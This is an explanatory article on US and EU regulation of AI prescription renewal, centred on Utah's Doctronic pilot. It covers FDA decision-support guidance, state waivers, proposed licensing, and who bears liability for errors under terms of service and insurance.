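In US law, software meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease is generally a medical device. Congress exempted some decision support in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains how the agency reads that exemption. Software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from sensors or laboratory instruments.
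2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single test result.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

The chart checks at Penn Medicine and the Mayo Clinic seem to fit the exemption easily. The guidance lists similar functions as exempt, including drug interaction alerts, reminders about overdue blood sugar tests and warnings about low potassium when a physician orders digoxin.

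A drafted renewal is a harder case because software that gives one specific treatment instruction fails the third condition. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For a stable patient with recent tests, renewal at the same dose may be the only sensible option. For the lisinopril patient with the old kidney test, a clinician could reasonably choose either a short or a full supply, with a blood test in both cases. A draft that offers only "90 tablets, same dose" would therefore have a weaker claim to the exemption than a list of options.

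The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing the software's data, method and test results in plain language. The software should also show what is unknown about the patient, including missing values, so a draft for this patient should mention the overdue kidney test. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because the clinician would have too little time to check it. The FDA also cites automation bias as a reason for caution.

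But this condition concerns what the software allows a clinician to do, so a product could qualify even if its users approve renewals in bulk without opening a chart.

Insulin systems fail the first condition because they analyse patterns. The FDA counts a single glucose result as medical information but treats repeated readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern, and software that analyses such patterns remains a device. The agency authorised Control-IQ in 2019. Its separate 2023 guidance on devices that measure the patient and adjust treatment themselves covers problems such as sensor faults and the return of control to a person.

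| Design | Probable status under FDA rules | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software shows test dates and protocol rules | Exempt | The clinician can check the data |
| Software drafts a renewal | Exempt or unenforced in simple cases, uncertain in others | It may direct the clinician towards one answer |
| Insulin controller | Device | It analyses repeated sensor readings |
| Software renews alone | Device, though Utah and Doctronic disagree | No clinician receives a recommendation |

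Under the guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. The guidance leaves the details to older policies, and the law firm Covington (2026) says it offers nothing new on tools for patients. According to LaRocco and colleagues, the FDA has not cleared any autonomous prescribing service.

### What Utah waived

Utah's waivers are in a schedule to the agreement between Doctronic, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's licensing division. They cover only the renewal service, and Doctronic loses them if either side ends the agreement.

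| Rule | Whose rule | Position under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Only licensed people may prescribe | Utah | The division will not enforce it against approved renewals |
| Telehealth providers may not prescribe solely from a patient's own account of their history | Utah | Doctronic complies if it follows the agreed workflow |
| Telehealth providers must keep medical records and give patients access | Utah | Does not apply to the software |
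| Clinicians must meet standards of professional conduct | Utah | Not enforced against a clinician who is only the named prescriber |
| Privacy, data security and disclosure to users | Utah and federal | Still apply |
| Injured patients may seek compensation | Mainly Utah | Still applies |
| Medical devices need federal authorisation | Federal | Utah cannot waive it |
| Prescription drugs need a licensed practitioner's prescription | Federal | Utah cannot waive it |

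The unusual waiver for named prescribers protects clinicians whose names appear on renewals that the software decided, provided they do not deal directly with the patient or another health care provider. A named physician who phoned the patient about a missing kidney test could lose that protection. This is partly reasonable, because a physician who talks to the patient is exercising judgement and should answer for it, but it also gives physicians a reason not to call.

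Utah's agreement with Doctronic keeps the company subject to every federal law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) describes both state and federal laws as obstacles to AI prescribing and reports that Utah officials waived those requirements, but this can be true only of the state laws.

One of these laws, on misbranding, makes it an offence to supply a prescription drug without a licensed practitioner's prescription. In a New England Journal of Medicine article, the law professors Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen and the physician Ravi Parikh ask whether AI prescribing breaks this law, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*. A licensed physician's name on the renewal might satisfy the law, but a court could still question whether a physician who never saw the request prescribed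 anything.

### Why the FDA has not stepped in

Utah and Doctronic argue that renewing a prescription is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) replies that the service meets the definition of a device in FDA guidance. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (2026) points out that Doctronic's proposal to the state promises a "comprehensive medical assessment" that mirrors a licensed physician's decision-making. This supports Bressman's argument, but it also supports Utah's, because it describes the work of a practitioner.

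Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, told IT Brief UK that the system could fall under state authority because it acts as a practitioner, but that the FDA also claims authority over AI that diagnoses or treats disease.

The FDA declined to comment on the pilot and called it outside its remit, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an account by the law firm Dinsmore. The Associated Press reported in July that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. Doctronic's executives would not tell the AP whether they had asked for the FDA's permission.

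Private parties generally can't sue to enforce federal device law. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) quotes an article's warning that "nothing will happen" if the FDA takes no action against Doctronic. Like the state's medical board in April, the group has urged Utah to suspend the programme pending a review of its legality and safety.

### A federal bill and a federal research programme

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238) would let AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorises it to prescribe the drug in question and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it. LaRocco and colleagues describe the condition as authorisation by a state or the FDA, but the bill requires both. The bill alone would not legalise Utah's pilot, because Doctronic would still need one of these FDA decisions.

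The bill had not left committee by April 2026, according to Bressman. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, it lapses and a member would have to reintroduce it. Bressman reads the bill as a sign that the present law is unsettled at best. That is reasonable, though members of Congress also propose bills to confirm what they think the law already allows.

ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds health research, supports the development of AI agents that would help manage heart disease, including patients' medicines, through its ADVOCATE programme. Another AI system would supervise these agents. The programme aims for FDA authorisation, a route that Doctronic has avoided. If it succeeds, it could show what evidence the FDA wants for software of this kind.

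### Other states

State licensing laws already reserve prescribing for people, so AI prescribing remains banned unless a state acts to permit it. States that want to permit it have so far taken two approaches.

The first is Utah's, a temporary waiver in a regulatory sandbox. The Utah Department of Commerce's announcement of the pilot, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, named Arizona and Texas as states with AI sandboxes and Wyoming as one preparing its own. By July, Perrone listed Texas and Wyoming among the states waiving rules for AI. Doctronic was in talks to enter Arizona and Wyoming, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026).

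The other approach is to license the software itself. Perrone reports that legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

Bressman favours licensing but wants national standards. He compares the present with American medicine before 1910, when Abraham Flexner's survey of medical schools exposed wide differences in training and led to common requirements. States still license physicians separately but rely on much the same education and exams. He argues that generative AI, which can interpret tests, choose doses and counsel patients, resembles a clinician more than a device with one narrow function. An exam would not be enough, because models can do well on one and still invent facts or agree too readily with a patient.

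The comparison with physicians has limits. A company can replace its model overnight, so a software licence would have to apply to a particular version or require new tests after each important change. The licence would also give a regulator more power than a medical board has over one physician, since suspending it would stop every copy of the software. Patients would then need another way to get their medicine.

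### Europe

The European Union's medical device regulation puts treatment devices in its highest risk class, class III, if they include a diagnostic function that largely determines the treatment. The regulation names closed-loop systems as an example. An insulin controller fits because it measures glucose and sets the dose. Renewal software takes no measurement, so the rule probably does not cover it. A different rule would classify it by how much harm its decisions could do.

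The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices with AI. Developers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its results and stop it. The Act doesn't require a clinician to approve every decision, so an end-to-end system could comply if trained staff monitored it and could intervene. National laws on who may prescribe would still apply.

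The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, gave makers of AI in medical devices until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending that deadline to as late as August 2028.

In 2017, the European Parliament proposed that whoever trains a system should bear more responsibility the more the system can learn and act alone. According to the review *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*, European liability law does not tie a company's responsibility to its software's autonomy in this way. A newer EU directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, explicitly counts software as a product, so a patient can claim for an injury from defective software without proving that the maker was careless.

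### A physician's mistake and a software mistake

Suppose someone renews the lisinopril patient's prescription for 90 days without a new kidney test. The patient's potassium is already too high, and a few weeks later they are in hospital with a dangerous heart rhythm.

If a physician made the decision, the patient knows whom to sue. The physician owed the patient a duty of care, holds a licence that can be revoked and usually has malpractice insurance. The patient still has to prove that a careful physician would have ordered the test and that the result would have prevented the injury.

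In an August 2026 JAMA Internal Medicine article, summarised by Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues contrast this short line of responsibility with the one for an automated renewal, where they name five parties. The table applies their list to this patient.

| Party | Why the patient might blame it | A likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Its software renewed the drug without a test | The patient accepted terms that limit its liability |
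| Physician under contract | Reviewed earlier requests, which helped the software to advance | Never saw this request |
| State agency | Allowed the pilot | The agreement is not an endorsement |
| Pharmacy | Supplied the tablets | Had no test results and no reason to doubt the renewal |
| Patient | Said their blood tests were fine | Could not know that a newer test was needed |

The contrast is slightly overstated, because a renewal at an ordinary clinic can also involve a nurse, an employer and a software company. But one person at the clinic has usually approved the request, and no one does so in an end-to-end system.

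The injured patient may also struggle to get evidence, since Doctronic doesn't have to give patients a medical record. A court could order the company to hand over its logs, but Doctronic's terms require individual arbitration, where patients often have less power to demand documents.

### Terms of service and insurance

Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, called the pilot's safeguards meaningful in her commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. She takes the case for the pilot seriously because emailed renewal requests add unpaid work to prescribers' days and many long-term prescriptions change little. But she found that the company's terms of service disclaimed liability, which left it unclear who would be liable for errors.

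The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reached a similar view in its May memorandum. The terms it reviewed stated that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and denied that the service created a doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, the cap would exceed $200 only if a patient paid for more than 50 renewals in six months.

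The office objected that Doctronic was exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes physicians to malpractice claims. It proposed three main changes:

- remove the malpractice clause and put nothing in its place
- delete the denial of a doctor–patient relationship for AI renewals
- lift the cap on damages for claims about renewals

The memorandum also asked for changes to related disclaimers, but it did not mention arbitration. Nobody has publicly confirmed that Doctronic made any of these changes. Nonalgorithmic's summary of the August article suggests the company had not made all of them, because Jaiswal and colleagues still found a cap on damages and a denial of the relationship, though they may have read the terms some months before publication.

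The agreement preserves patients' legal remedies against the company. American courts have often refused to enforce waivers of liability for negligence in medical care, so they might not enforce these terms either. A patient would first have to find a lawyer willing to challenge the terms in court.

Doctronic's public statements are much more generous than those terms. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK that "we will take the risk", and the company has bought malpractice insurance for its AI. The physician Saag writes in *AI Prescribing Has Entered the Chat* that the policy holds the software to the same standard as a physician. He thinks Doctronic is in effect taking on the prescriber's liability.

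Malpractice insurance generally pays what the insured company owes. If the company's terms cap a patient's claim at $200, the insurer may owe little more. Lifting that cap would do more for an injured patient than the policy does alone. The policy's total limit also matters because one software fault can injure many people. A typical physician's policy pays up to $1 million per claim and $3 million per year. Under those limits, 20 patients with claims of $500,000 each would share $3 million, though their claims total $10 million.

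Mello told Marketplace that courts had not yet decided whether a company like Doctronic has the same responsibility as a physician who signs a prescription, mostly because no one had brought the question to them. She considers most of the drugs in the pilot low-risk but warns of "scope creep", in which approval for one use of AI soon leads to a much larger role than planned.

### Clinicians who sign without control

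When AI only assists, the clinician generally stays liable. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* explains that most legal experts treat the AI as a tool, so a physician who carelessly follows bad advice is responsible for the result. If using AI becomes part of normal care, a physician may also be liable for ignoring good advice. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* describes a brief in JAMA Health Forum that calls this a "no-win" situation, because physicians must rely on tools whose workings they can't inspect and still bear full responsibility.

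Contracts can add to the burden. In a June 2026 opinion article on KevinMD, a clinician warns that many clinicians accept, without reading them, agreements in which AI vendors have already decided which duties fall on the prescriber.

LaRocco and colleagues fear the same outcome for autonomous prescribing. The AI would act, and a clinician would nominally sign and take the blame for decisions they couldn't meaningfully check. The survey respondents placed more responsibility on organisations, and the evidence on review supports them. If a reviewer has under three minutes and the same incomplete record as the software, a missed error may be weak evidence about the reviewer's competence.

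Utah's protection for named prescribers only partly addresses this fear. It stops the licensing division from disciplining them, but the agreement leaves patients free to sue. It also may not cover the physicians who review renewals in phase one, since their role goes beyond being named as prescribers.

A clinician who had no part in the renewal could also face new duties. Etkin and Joralemon (2026) argue in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* that malpractice law may come to require clinicians to ask patients whether they have had prescribing advice from AI. They cite a test in which ChatGPT wrongly reported no interaction between the Covid drug Paxlovid and verapamil, a heart drug. A family doctor who doesn't know about a Doctronic renewal might have a similar duty to ask, which is another reason for the service to notify the patient's clinic.

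### Making the company pay

Lawmakers and regulators can put more of the liability on the company that develops the software. LaRocco and colleagues suggest dividing liability according to the cause of the software's uncertainty. A clinician would be liable for a choice among several reasonable treatments, while the developer would be liable if the software had too little data on similar patients and failed to detect this limitation.

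This also affects how carefully a company uses its software. Suppose one wrong renewal in 50 causes an injury worth $500,000, so that the average wrong renewal does $10,000 of harm. A review costs $5 and catches 60% of errors. By the rule in the previous section, a company that pays for all the harm should order a review whenever the chance of an error exceeds:

5 ÷ (0.6 × 10,000) = 0.08%

With damages capped at $200, the average wrong renewal costs the company only $4. A $5 review would save it at most $2.40, so it would lose money on the review even if it knew the renewal was wrong. Liability would give the company almost no reason to be careful, though it would still have other reasons, such as its reputation and the state's power to end the pilot.

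Removing the cap would not fully solve this, because many injured patients never make a claim. They may not connect a hospital stay with a renewal from weeks before. If only one in ten injured patients claims compensation, the company pays an average of $1,000 for every $10,000 of harm, and its threshold for review rises from 0.08% to 0.8%. A regulator would therefore still need to set the threshold, even for a company that accepts full liability.
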